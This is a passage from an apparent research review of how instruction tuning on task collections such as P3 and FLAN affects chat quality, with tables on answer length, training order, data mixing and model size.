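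| FLAN and Dolly, selected for Big-Bench Hard | 13,533 | 201 | 61 | 36.2% | 44.2% |
| Smaller selection from Dolly | 2,996 | 44 | 68 | 13.4% | 15.1% |
| LIMA | 1,030 | 42 | 443 | 33.1% | 32.9% |

Of the three equal-sized sets, the one with the longest answers did far better than the others. Increasing answer length from 8 words to 25 made hardly any difference. The Big-Bench Hard selection did slightly better than LIMA, whose answers are seven times as long. This fits the idea that FLAN-style prompts do little harm when the answers are a few sentences long.

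The other rows fit this pattern less well. The smaller Dolly selection has slightly longer answers than the Big-Bench Hard selection, but its win rate is 23 points lower. It also has fewer examples, and the three FLAN and Dolly selections differ in content as well as length because each targeted a different benchmark. Answer length seems to matter, but these figures don't separate its effect from that of content.

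### Computing the loss on requests too

The last column of the table tests a change that leaves the short answers exactly as they are. Shi and colleagues trained the model to predict the request as well as the response. For a request and response with *T* tokens in all, the loss becomes

L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, T,

leaving out the fixed markers of the chat template. In the MMLU selection, answers make up under 4% of the text. Ordinary fine-tuning computes its loss only on that small fraction, while the new loss uses the rest as well.

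The change roughly doubled the win rate on the two selections with the shortest answers and made no difference on LIMA. The group found that the change helps most when requests are long and answers are short, or when there are few examples. They attribute the benefit to less overfitting. With the new loss, the model trained on LIMA fit the training answers slightly worse (a loss of 1.45 per token, compared with 1.37) but fit answers from a different dataset better (1.17, compared with 1.32). On all seven datasets, the model's replies to training requests also overlapped less with the reference answers.

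The answers were equally short under both losses, so some of the harm must come from how strongly ordinary training pushes the model toward them. Still, a win rate of 10% is poor, and most of the gap between the two shortest-answer sets and the third remained. The group also found that the gains on samples from the Tülu V2 data did not come from longer replies, although that dataset's answers are already long.

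Another common guard against overfitting is to penalise the model for drifting from the base model's probabilities. With the larger Dolly selection, the penalty raised the average score on 18 NLP tasks from 45.5 back to the base model's 49.3, but it did so by keeping the model from learning much about being an assistant, and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 2.3% to almost zero.

*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gives requests and responses separate weights in the loss and covers 525 models trained with different loss weights. Ordinary fine-tuning sets the request weight to zero. Training on P3 with gradually higher request weights would show how much of P3's effect comes from overfitting to its answers.

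### Jokes without punchlines

The clearest sign of copying comes from a much smaller experiment. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, an assistant model with about a billion parameters, on about 870 questions from the game show *Family Feud*. A typical question is to name something people read besides books, and the answers are a word or two, such as "magazines". Jo then asked the model eight ordinary questions, 100 times each.

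The replies got shorter. About one story in three broke off early, and the jokes consistently ended after the setup, as in "Why did the scarecrow win an award?" Jo attributes this to the model having learned to produce the end marker. A joke without its punchline is a worse reply whether or not the judge prefers long answers.

A second model was trained on about a thousand opinion-survey questions with lettered options. Its answers were even shorter, a single letter each, yet Jo saw no discernible difference in its replies to the same eight questions. The survey training adjusted only the probabilities of the permitted letters at the first position, so it apparently didn't train the model to stop. If that explains the contrast, training on the end marker does more damage than training on the short answer itself. But this is one small model, and Jo judged the replies by reading them.

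Earlier results also suggest that copying isn't the full explanation. OpenAI's contractors wrote fairly short demonstrations, and GPT-3 trained on them easily beat the versions trained on FLAN and T0.

### Requests that are too alike

OpenAI's researchers blamed the poor results from P3 and FLAN partly on the datasets' lack of variety. On this view, a model needs practice with many kinds of request to learn to follow instructions in general. If so, a narrow dataset should produce a poor assistant even if its answers are long, and varied requests should work even with short answers.

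In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried training sets far narrower than any task collection. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B on one kind of task at a time, with 374 to 1,000 examples, then measured each model's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate against the same base model tuned on LIMA.

| Training data | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
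|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Worked solutions to math problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| LIMA's responses, without any requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |

When asked how US states got their names, the models trained on programs, math, poems or recipes gave reasonable answers. Only the chess model replied with a list of chess moves. The last row is even stronger evidence against a need for varied requests. Those models were trained on LIMA's responses with the requests left blank, and they still came close to the models that had seen the requests.

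A base model already seems able to match replies to requests. Hewitt and colleagues compared the probability Llama-2-7B gives to the right response with the probability it gives to a response written for some other request. The untuned model gave the right response the higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the LIMA-tuned model did so 77.4% of the time. However, the base model doesn't tend to write assistant-style replies.

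To show how small that missing piece might be, they left the base model untouched and multiplied its probabilities by those of a handwritten set of rules:

p(w | x) ∝ p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x),

where *w* is the next token and *x* is the text so far. One rule slowly raises the probability of ending the reply, another discourages repetition, and the third shifts the probabilities of 15 tokens, such as "I" and the left angle bracket. Together they took Llama-2-7B from a win rate of 2.4% to 24.4%, slightly more than the best of the narrow datasets. Without the rule about ending, the rate was only 10.4%, a bigger drop than from removing either of the others.

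This helps explain why a model trained on task collections can do better than its base model but worse than one trained on chat data. P3 gives the model many examples of stopping, and the stopping rule is the most valuable of the three. But that rule makes stopping gradually more likely as the reply gets longer, while P3's targets end after a word or two.

The models trained on narrow datasets were still far behind, with the poetry model winning only about 23% of its comparisons. The experiment shows that narrow requests can be enough for basic instruction-following, but it doesn't show that P3's answers would work as well, because every task except chess involved writing something of reasonable length. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chess failed partly because nearly all games start with one of a few moves. This may be relevant to P3, since its classification answers also start with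 one of a few words.

The best evidence that variety helps is the Self-Instruct experiment on GPT-3, where training on varied requests with fairly short answers worked better than training on task data. But that advantage did not appear on LLaMA, and CodeAlpaca's narrow requests produced a much better chatbot than P3. Variety probably improves an assistant, but a lack of it is probably not P3's main problem.

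### Mistaking the task

A model that answers every question with "True" might have lost the ability to do anything else, or it might still have that ability but be too ready to treat any input as a true-or-false question. Its answers would be the same in either case, so researchers have tried to restore the missing ability or prevent its loss.

*Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) describes an extreme case. Wang's team fine-tuned mT5, a 13-billion-parameter multilingual model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another by writing "True" or "False". They then gave it trivia questions, each with one worked example in the prompt. After 300 training steps, the model answered 90% of the trivia questions with "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it also gave one of those two answers more than 99% of the time when asked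 to translate English into German.

Researchers call this format specialisation, and they tested when it happens by shuffling the labels. Data with random labels still shows that answers are "True" or "False" but not which one is right, so a model training on it can learn only the format. At the start of training, the shuffled data pushed the model's parameters in almost the same direction as the real data, with a cosine similarity near 1. By step 400, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2. So the model learns the answer format first and the content of the task later.

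Their remedy, ProMoT, takes advantage of this order:

1. Freeze the model and train only a short string of artificial input vectors, called a soft prompt, on the task. The soft prompt absorbs most of the format.
2. Freeze the soft prompt and train the model itself with the prompt still in place, so the model mainly learns what the prompt couldn't capture.
3. For any request that needs a different format, remove the soft prompt.

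ProMoT did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the trained task and did much less damage to performance on other tasks. In one example, the models had to summarise a report on Lewis Hamilton's win at the Italian Grand Prix. The untuned model named the wrong race, the ordinarily tuned model wrote "True", and the ProMoT model gave a correct one-sentence summary. Learning to compare sentences did not harm summarising, and may have helped, when the model was kept from picking up the answer format as well.

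ProMoT prevents the loss, which isn't quite the same as showing that a damaged model still has the ability. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, tested models that had already lost some. They propose that a language model implicitly works out which task a prompt calls for, and that fine-tuning biases this guess toward the tasks in the training data. One way to write the idea is

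p(y | x) = Σ p(t | x) · p(y | x, t), summed over possible tasks t.

The first factor is the model's guess about the task, and the second is how it would answer if that were the task.

Suppose someone asks whether it's safe to eat rice left out overnight, and an assistant treats this as a request for advice with probability 0.9 and as a yes-or-no quiz question with probability 0.1. Training on a task collection might raise the second probability to 0.8. The user would then get a bare "No" four times out of five, even though the model could still explain the risk as well as before.

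The recovery test changes which task the model infers from a prompt without changing the rest of the model. Fine-tuning data is mostly in English, so Kotha and colleagues translated the prompts into other languages, which makes them look less like the training tasks without changing the task itself. This recovered some of the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which instruction tuning had weakened, and some of the ordinary reasoning that training on code had weakened. Translation can't restore an ability that training has erased, so at least part of each ability must have survived.

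Other evidence suggests that much of what models learn from task collections is format. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, removed the meaning from their task descriptions and left only the permitted forms of answer. Models trained on these did about as well as models trained on the full descriptions. With little training data, instruction-tuned models scored 43% on unfamiliar classification tasks, compared with 42.6% for random guessing and 30% for the untuned model. Much of the gain from tuning could therefore have come from learning to give an answer in the right form. This is consistent with the finding that datasets with low perplexity help most, since such data mainly brings out what the base model can already do.

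If misreading is the problem, the harm should depend on the request. Hewitt and colleagues saw something like this in their math-trained model. When requests were very similar to its training problems, it used the style and notation of those problems. It answered most other requests normally, except that it tended to end with four hash signs and a number, as every training answer did. A model trained on P3 might therefore write good stories but give bare answers to questions that look like quiz items. If copying is the problem, the loss should be more general and also affect open-ended requests, which made up most of what OpenAI's customers wanted.

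This is hard to reconcile with mT5 answering a translation request with "True". mT5 was trained on only two possible answers, while the math solutions were all different. Training on answers with almost no variety may cause a model to give one of them regardless of the request. P3 falls somewhere between the two because it has many tasks, but many of them allow only a few answers.

Misreading might also explain a result in Jo's paper. Training on the opinion surveys made the model worse at MMLU's exam questions on almost every topic shown, even though the surveys are also multiple choice. Training on *Family Feud* improved its MMLU results. Jo suggests that training on opinions labeled with letters somehow confused the model about letters in general.

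The survey training taught the model to match the spread of public answers, such as 53.8% calling education spending a top priority and 34.0% calling it an important but lesser one. That would make the model less certain. But being less certain doesn't by itself change which answer the model ranks first, so the training must have changed its first choice on some exam questions. Perhaps it had started to answer exam questions as if they were poll questions, picking the popular answer. Jo didn't test this, but rewording the exam questions so that they look nothing like a survey would be one way to check.

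In Jo's experiment, the training that raised exam scores made the model's jokes and stories worse, while its ordinary replies stayed as good after the training that lowered its scores. The same mismatch between benchmarks and chat appeared with P3, in a much larger model.

Researchers have so far run these recovery tests on trivia, translation, reasoning and learning from examples, but not on the quality of a chatbot's replies after training on P3 or FLAN. I find misreading the most convincing explanation for the extreme cases, but we don't know how much of a three-point loss in a mixed dataset it explains.

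### Too little capacity for both

The remaining explanation is limited model capacity. Each update adjusts the same parameters, so an update that improves classification may undo part of what the model has learned about conversation. A large model can find parameter values that work for both, while a small one has to compromise. The alignment cost C(N) should therefore be highest in small models and shrink toward zero as N increases.

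Wei and colleagues and the P3 group both made similar suggestions. Wang and colleagues cite work by Ramasesh and others that found larger models less prone to forgetting. They add that this work mostly involved tasks with similar formats, such as one classification task after another, and moving from labels to long replies may be a different problem.

Several of the results above count against this explanation. A 13-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have run out of capacity after 300 steps of learning to write "True" or "False". Translating a prompt brought back other abilities, which wouldn't have happened if task data had overwritten them. Computing the loss on requests gives the model much more to learn, so by this explanation it should have crowded out chat ability, but it improved the replies. Shi and colleagues saw the same benefit in a 13-billion-parameter model.

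Harder skills could still compete for a model's capacity. Writing an insightful reply may take much more capacity than stopping at the right time, and the tests for lost ability mostly cover simple tasks.

A smaller loss in larger models could fit both the capacity explanation and the misreading explanation, because a larger model has more capacity but may also be better at telling a quiz question from a request for advice. Comparing model sizes is necessary, but separating the two explanations takes a further test.

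### An experiment to tell them apart

The most informative experiment would keep the prompts fixed and vary only the answers. It could start from the mixture of 20,000 Alpaca examples and 20,000 P3 examples that lowered LLaMA-2's chat scores. The same person or model would rewrite each known correct P3 answer into four versions with the same conclusion: a bare label, a full sentence, an explanation of about 50 words and one of about 200. Any wording that demands a one-word answer would have to be removed from the prompts, since each prompt must fit all four versions.

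Longer answers would also give P3 more influence over training because they contain more tokens. Averaging the loss within each answer would make every example count equally. A model trained on Alpaca alone would be the baseline.

| Explanation | If P3's answers get longer | A further test |
|---|---|---|
| Copying short answers | The loss shrinks on every kind of request | Reply length follows the length of the P3 answers |
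| Requests too alike | The loss stays about the same | Replacing P3 with varied requests that have one-word answers removes it |
| Mistaking the task | The loss shrinks, mainly on requests that resemble P3's | Rewording or translating a request gets a good reply from the same model |
| Too little capacity | The loss stays or grows, because there is more to learn | Larger models lose less, and rewording doesn't help |

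The evaluation should report win rates with and without a correction for length, and people should also judge a sample of the replies. If training on longer P3 answers restored only the uncorrected rate, the original loss probably came mostly from GPT-4's bias toward long replies. If it restored both rates, training on short answers had also made the content of the replies worse.

The loss to be explained is small, so each combination of answer version and model size would need several training runs. Four versions at two sizes, with three runs each, would mean 24 fine-tuned models, not counting the baselines. Training these models at 7 and 13 billion parameters would take a modest amount of computing compared with training the 1,070 models in Harada and colleagues' study.

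## Task data before, after or alongside chat data

In the experiments so far, task data has either replaced chat data or been used alongside it in the same training run. A developer can also train in stages, such as tasks first and conversation afterwards. If a model copies the form of the answers it was most recently trained on, the order should matter a great deal, and training on chat data last might undo much of the loss in alignment.

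### Six orders of training

In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B on three datasets, one after another, in every possible order. The chat data was ShareGPT, with 86,000 conversations. The other two were CodeAlpaca and a math set with 110,000 worked solutions to 7,500 grade-school problems. Neither closely resembles P3 or FLAN, because programs and worked solutions are much longer than the labels in those collections. The results therefore only suggest what a task collection would do.

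| Training order | MT-Bench | GSM (math) | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 5.88 | 11.1 | 10.4 |
| Code, math, chat | 5.72 | 31.4 | 15.9 |
| Math, code, chat | 5.65 | 29.7 | 15.9 |
| Code, chat, math | 4.70 | 48.2 | 9.8 |
| Chat, code, math | 4.59 | 48.2 | 7.9 |
| Chat, math, code | 3.79 | 37.6 | 15.9 |
| Math, chat, code | 3.68 | 26.5 | 16.5 |

The model scored at most 0.23 points below the chat-only model on MT-Bench's ten-point scale when chat data came last, but lost between 1.2 and 2.2 points when math or code came last. MT-Bench includes some math and coding questions, which should have favored the models that finished on those subjects, so their loss on ordinary conversation may be larger than their average loss.

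Training on chat data last lowered math accuracy to about 30%, compared with 49.1% after training on math alone.

Training on code hurt chat performance more than training on math did, which is odd because the model trained only on code had a much better chat score (4.30) than the one trained only on math (2.53). When code came last, the model scored lower on chat than the code-only model, even though it had trained on 86,000 conversations earlier.

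The similarity of the requests may explain this. In the middle layers of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, Dong and colleagues found that the representations of math problems were somewhat separate from those of other requests, while those of coding and chat requests overlapped. They used the overlap to explain why models forget coding skills in later training stages, but it could also explain how training on tasks affects chat. A model can easily distinguish a math problem from a request for advice, so it can learn a special way of answering math problems without changing how it gives advice. Coding requests are harder to separate from chat. This fits the idea that task-tuned models confuse one kind of request with another, and it would make P3's everyday questions more harmful than its stranger fill-in-the-blank items. The evidence is thin because it comes from a plot of 100 requests per dataset.

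### Public models tuned on tasks

Fine-tuning a finished assistant for a particular job means training on chat data first and task data last. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) measured what such models lose by comparing public fine-tuned versions of two small assistants, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, with the originals on 15 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, refusal of harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning. None measures the quality of ordinary replies, so the results concern harmlessness and benchmark skill.

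The paper's averages are hard to use here because the Llama group includes the base model from before assistant training, and both groups include models tuned on harmful data or altered to stop them refusing. The next table includes only the five models that developers had apparently tuned for coding or for function calling (writing commands that other software can run). It shows the change from the original assistant in percentage points, and negative numbers are always worse.

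| Model | Harmful requests | Cyberattacks | Unneeded refusals | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, function calling (APIGen-FC) | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Llama, function calling (Instruct-v2-FC) | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| Llama, code (code-instruct) | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| Qwen, code (Sushi-Coder) | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| Qwen, function calling (Qwen3-1.7B-FC) | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

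Further tuning weakened the safety training of four of the five models, making them more willing to comply with harmful requests. Unlike the base models in the Tülu study, all five started out as assistants with some safety training.

The Qwen function-calling model, by contrast, scored 18.5 points better on harmful requests and almost 30 points worse on harmless ones, so it seems to have become less likely to answer either. It may have responded with function calls when users wanted a sentence, and the judges may have counted those as refusals. Han and Takahashi don't test this explanation, but if it's right, the model became less useful without really becoming safer.

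Han and Takahashi compared twelve models, and general knowledge scores fell in all of them, by an average of 9.5 points for Llama and 9.2 for Qwen. The scores came from MMLU and Big-Bench Hard, academic benchmarks of the kind that FLAN usually helps with. Narrow task tuning can therefore reduce a chat model's academic accuracy as well. But the models' developers used many different methods, and Han and Takahashi chose models partly for the quality of their documentation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of task data.

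### Starting from a task-tuned model

Google's Flan-T5 models can be used to test the opposite order. According to the catalog *Transformer models* (2023), Google made them by fine-tuning its T5 models on 1,836 tasks, at sizes from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. If task tuning does lasting damage, a chatbot built on Flan-T5 should be worse than one built on T5.

*LaMini-LM* (Wu, Waheed and colleagues, 2023) trained T5 and Flan-T5 models on the same 2.58 million instructions, with answers written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. The table gives average scores on 15 NLP benchmarks before and after this training. The Flan-T5 models are slightly larger than their T5 counterparts.

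| Size (T5 / Flan-T5) | Starting from T5 | Starting from Flan-T5 | Flan-T5's lead, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61M / 77M | 44.4 → 47.6 | 51.1 → 51.3 | 6.7 → 3.7 |
| 223M / 248M | 48.9 → 55.8 | 59.7 → 58.9 | 10.8 → 3.1 |
| 738M / 783M | 52.9 → 56.8 | 66.3 → 60.8 | 13.4 → 4.0 |

Flan-T5 kept a lead of three or four points at every size, but the new training removed more of its advantage in the larger models. In another case of the alignment tax, the largest Flan-T5 lost 5.5 points on average and 22 on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

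Eight people graded the quality of the models' answers to 114 of the user-style instructions from the Self-Instruct experiment. Wu and colleagues report that Flan-T5 struggled with such instructions before the new training, and that suitable fine-tuning can reduce the problem. At all three sizes, they recommend the chatbot built on Flan-T5 over the one built on T5 as the best overall. This is some evidence against lasting damage from the task training, although "overall" includes the benchmarks, where Flan-T5 already had an advantage.

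The largest models got the same grades on the two replies printed for each. Both wrote acceptable study notes on US history, with errors, and both failed to describe the fantasy series *The Witcher*. The Flan-T5 version called it a German crime drama directed by Christopher Nolan. Models this small make so many factual mistakes that a slight difference in style might hardly affect their grades.

The new training data also weakens this test. About three quarters of the instructions came from P3 and FLAN or imitated them. GPT-3.5-Turbo was instructed to be as concise as possible, and its answers to P3's own prompts averaged only 21 tokens. The T5 models therefore got a lot of task training too, which would narrow any difference between the two starting points. Training both on Alpaca or ShareGPT alone would be a better comparison.

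Wu and colleagues also tested harmlessness by giving the models 1,000 toxic passages to continue. The three Flan-T5 models, from smallest to largest, produced 25, 30 and 29 toxic outputs before the new training and 46, 51 and 27 after it. LLaMA-7B, trained on the same data, went from 138 to 71. Flan-T5's initial counts may have been low partly because it wrote shorter replies, which have less room for offensive content. Wu and colleagues give no toxicity results for T5, so it is unclear whether FLAN contributed to those low counts.

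### Two-stage mixing

The experiment on training order leaves developers with a dilemma. Ending with chat data protects the replies, but the model loses much of what it learned about math. Dong and colleagues proposed a compromise called dual-stage mixed fine-tuning:

1. Train the base model on all the math and code data.
2. Train it on all the chat data, with a small fraction of the math and code data mixed back in.

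In their main experiment the fraction was 1/256, so the second stage combined the 86,000 conversations with 430 math examples and 78 code examples, which together made up about 0.6% of the total. They tried this at three model sizes.

| Training | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 13B | MT-Bench, 33B | GSM, 7B | GSM, 13B | GSM, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 5.88 | 6.13 | 6.63 | 11.1 | 14.0 | 26.1 |
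| Everything mixed together | 5.76 | 5.73 | 6.07 | 47.5 | 50.9 | 56.7 |
| Math and code, then chat | 6.02 | 5.93 | 6.43 | 32.6 | 40.5 | 44.2 |
| Two-stage mixing | 6.08 | 6.03 | 6.73 | 41.9 | 46.5 | 56.4 |

Mixing all the data together lowered the chat score by 0.12 points at 7B, 0.40 at 13B and 0.56 at 33B, compared with chat data alone. Two-stage mixing used nearly the same data and stayed within 0.1 points of the chat-only score or beat it. So in this experiment, most of the drop in chat score came from how the task data was added to training, not from including it. Two-stage mixing also kept almost all of the math gain at 33B, but at 7B its math score was nearly 6 points lower than the full mixture's.

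Small differences in the chat scores mean little, even though each score is an average of three evaluations. Training on code, then math, then chat gave a chat score 0.30 lower at 7B, and 0.30 higher at 33B, than training on code and math together before chat. The final stage was the same in both, so much of this difference is probably noise. The advantage of two-stage mixing over the full mixture is no larger than this at 7B and 13B (about 0.3), but it is 0.66 at 33B.

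Adding 430 math examples to the second stage raised the 7B model's math accuracy from 32.6% to 41.9%. The 78 code examples presumably contributed little. Training the base model on 430 math examples alone gave 12.7%, so that few examples can't have taught the model most of what it regained. The chat stage must have left much of the model's math ability intact but made the model less likely to use it, which fits the results from translated prompts.

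The chat score fell as the share of math and code data reused in the second stage rose from a quarter to all of it. But when Dong and colleagues used a single stage and varied only the ratio, they saw no significant change in chat scores. This held even with about 1,300 conversations and up to 130,000 math and code examples, a ratio of nearly 100 to 1. The result is hard to reconcile with the losses from full mixing at 13B and 33B, unless the larger models are more sensitive.

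Chat data could well conflict more with a task collection such as P3 than with math data. Removing the code and math conversations from ShareGPT, which left 63,000 of the 86,000, reduced the conflict between the datasets. Dong and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences between those conversations and the specialised data. If they are right, mixing does the most harm when two datasets answer similar requests in different ways. Chat data contains many factual questions with full replies, and P3 contains similar questions with bare answers.

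The group did not try the method on FLAN or P3. They mixed three ordinary NLP datasets, for question answering, translation and finding names in text, but scored the models only on those tasks. It would be simple to train on FLAN first and then on chat data mixed with a few hundred FLAN examples. The math results suggest that the second stage would need very little FLAN to keep the benchmark gains, and so little might not make the replies much worse.

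### Choosing the weights with a formula

Most developers still put everything into one mixture and have to decide how much of each kind to include. Trying every combination is too expensive. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, estimate the best shares from a few small training runs. For each category of data, such as math, they assume that the loss on held-out examples follows

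L = C · (n + k · m^α)^(−β) + E,

where *n* is the number of training tokens from that category and *m* is the number from all the others. The term k · m^α converts the other data into an equivalent amount of data from the category itself. *E* is the loss that would remain however much data the model had, and β determines how quickly the rest shrinks.

The method has four steps:

1. Train a model on a small, equal sample from every category.
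2. For each category in turn, repeat the training with a third, half, twice and three times as much of its data, leaving the other categories alone.
3. Fit the five constants for each category to the resulting losses.
4. Find the shares that give the lowest total predicted loss for the full amount of data.

The method needs 13 small runs for three categories. With Llama-3.2-3B and samples of 660,000 tokens each, the fitted value of β was 0.051 for general instructions, 0.044 for code and 0.043 for math. Ignoring the contribution of other data, doubling the general instructions would therefore remove about 3.5% of the loss above *E*, and doubling the math data would remove about 2.9%. Each further doubling takes twice as many tokens and removes the same percentage of a smaller remaining loss. Adding tokens from another category soon reduces the loss more, so the method tends to give every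 category a reasonable share.

Li and colleagues compared their mixture with 21 others of the same three categories, using four models and three amounts of data. On average, its perplexity was only 0.66% higher than that of the best of the 21.

The formula can't represent the kind of harm that adding P3 did, because all the fitted values of *k* are positive and any other data therefore counts as a little extra data for the category in question. Adding FLAN to a fixed amount of chat data can therefore only lower the predicted chat loss, though a mixture could still have too little chat data. The small runs also keep *m* fixed while fitting each category, so they don't show how the effect of other data changes as its amount grows.

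### Reweighting Tülu 3 and the Orca collection

Li and colleagues also applied the method to Tülu 3, a later recipe in the series. They divided its data into six skills (general requests, knowledge recall, math, code, following precise instructions, and safety). About half of the original data is math. Their method reduced that share and gave more weight to categories such as following precise instructions. The table compares the average over six kinds of benchmark with the score on IFEval, which tests whether replies obey explicit instructions.

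| Base model | Average: original weights | Average: new weights | IFEval: original weights | IFEval: new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 50.4 | 54.5 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.4 | 68.0 | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.1 | 63.8 | 65.3 | 51.2 |

The averages improved, but much simpler rules did about as well. Giving each category the same number of tokens scored 63.6 with the 70B model, and giving each the same number of examples scored 68.5 with the 32B model.

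IFEval is the closest of these tests to what a chatbot user would notice, and the 70B model's score on it fell by 14 points, even though the model's perplexity on held-out examples of precise instructions improved from 2.17 to 2.06. Li and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted, because they had to repeat the limited supply of such examples to reach the new share. Since validation loss improved here while the skill itself got worse, a developer who chose a FLAN share by validation loss alone could likewise pick one that makes the chatbot worse.

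The experiment doesn't show whether a recipe like Tülu 3 should leave out FLAN altogether, because the six categories are based on skills and any task-collection data would be spread among them. It also didn't use a judge to evaluate open-ended replies.

The Orca collection is more relevant to this question because its categories are the data behind T0, FLAN and Natural Instructions, plus a set of worked reasoning examples. The method did not help here. Validation loss did not predict benchmark results, and every weighting gave a similar average. Li and colleagues point out that a category such as FLAN contains many different tasks, so it is hard to know which are useful. Choosing individual tasks from FLAN may therefore matter more than setting its overall share.

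A smaller test suggests that even a specialised model may need less task data than its developer would expect. Li and colleagues used their formula to choose the training mixture for a model that answers medical research questions. The mixture was 67.7% general instructions and 32.3% medical questions. The model answered 76.8% of the test questions correctly, compared with 76.4% after training on the same amount of purely medical data. The difference is too small to show that the general data helped, but replacing two thirds of the task data with it did no visible harm.

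## Whether the cost changes with model size

Adding P3 lowered chat scores at both 7 and 13 billion parameters, and slightly more at 13. Whether that counts as "consistent across sizes" depends on what the phrase means. In terms of the alignment cost C(N), it could mean any of four things:

- Same sign: C(N) is above zero at every size.
- Same absolute loss: C(N) is the same number of points at every size.
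- Same relative loss: C(N) is the same percentage of the score with chat data alone.
- Steady trend: C(N) only rises, or only falls, as N increases.

If a small model drops from 40 to 36 and a large one from 80 to 76, both lose 4 points, but the small model loses 10% of its score and the large one 5%. A steady trend is the hardest to establish because it takes at least three sizes, since any difference between only two looks like a rise or a fall.

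### What each study can support

The table covers the studies that measured the quality of open-ended replies. Losses run from the smallest model to the largest.

| Study | Sizes | Comparison | Measure and loss | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 175B | FLAN or T0 data instead of demonstrations | Human preference: task-tuned model chosen 30% or 27% of the time | Sign, at one size |
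| Wang and colleagues, on P3 | 7B, 13B | P3 added to chat or code data | FLASK: 2.8, 3.6 points | Same sign |
| Tülu | 7B, 13B | FLAN V2, CoT and Dolly added to Open Assistant | Win rate: 22.7, 23.1 points | Same sign, same absolute loss |
| Tülu | 7B, 13B, 30B, 65B | Six datasets, including FLAN V2 and CoT, added to ShareGPT | Win rate: 13.8, 14.0, 6.8, 11.8 points | Same sign, no steady trend |
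| QLoRA | 7B, 13B, 33B, 65B | FLAN V2 instead of Open Assistant | Percentage of ChatGPT's score: 42.2, 43.4, 59.8, 50.9 points | Same sign, no steady trend |
| Harada and colleagues | 7B to 9B | FLAN subsets against no tuning | Twelve benchmarks, two of them chat tests: most scores fell | Sign across model families, nothing about size |
| Dong and colleagues | 7B, 13B, 33B | Math and code mixed into ShareGPT | MT-Bench: 0.12, 0.40, 0.56 points | Rising trend, but not for a task collection |

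There is good evidence that the effect has the same direction across model sizes. Every comparison with chat data in the table showed a loss, at sizes from 7 to 175 billion parameters. But most of these studies replaced the chat data or changed several datasets at once. Only the P3 experiment added a task collection, and nothing else, to a fixed amount of chat data.

The additions to Open Assistant produced the most consistent absolute loss, about 23 points at both 7B and 13B, which is a relative loss of 44% and 40% respectively. The four gaps between Tülu and ShareGPT look more uneven, but each has a standard error of about 2.4 points from the choice of test prompts alone. A constant gap of 12 points would fit three of them well and differ from the 30B gap by about two standard errors. Harmlessness is harder to summarise because toxic output in the Tülu study varied erratically from one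 model size to the next.

Only Dong and colleagues found a steady trend, with larger models losing more. But the loss at 7B was smaller than the differences that seemed to be noise elsewhere in their results, so the evidence for the trend comes mainly from the two larger models.

### How certain the P3 losses are

The P3 experiment has no error bars, but a rough calculation shows how much chance could contribute. Assume that a model's scores on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 20 points, equal to one mark on FLASK's scale of 1 to 5. The study doesn't report the spread, so this figure is a guess. With 1,180 prompts and independent errors, the standard error of one model's average score is

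20 / √1180 ≈ 0.58.

A loss is the difference between two averages, so its standard error is √2 times the 0.58 of a single average, or about 0.82. The published losses of 2.8 and 3.6 are each the mean of two losses (from adding P3 to Alpaca and to CodeAlpaca), so each has a standard error of about 0.58. The difference between them has a standard error of about 0.82.

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | Estimate ÷ standard error |
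|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss at 7B | 2.8 | 0.58 | 4.8 |
| Mean loss at 13B | 3.6 | 0.58 | 6.2 |
| Growth in the mean loss | 0.8 | 0.82 | 1.0 |
| Growth when P3 joins Alpaca and CodeAlpaca together (1.6 to 4.2) | 2.6 | 1.16 | 2.2 |
| Growth averaged over all three comparisons | 1.4 | 0.67 | 2.1 |

Researchers usually take a result seriously only if it is at least about two standard errors from zero. The losses easily meet that threshold, but chance could well explain the growth of 0.8 points.

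The larger growth, from 1.6 to 4.2, is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a gap that large in a single comparison about 2.6% of the time. But it is the largest of three gaps, and the probability that at least one of three would be that large by chance is about 7%. Including it in the average makes the growth look only slightly more convincing.

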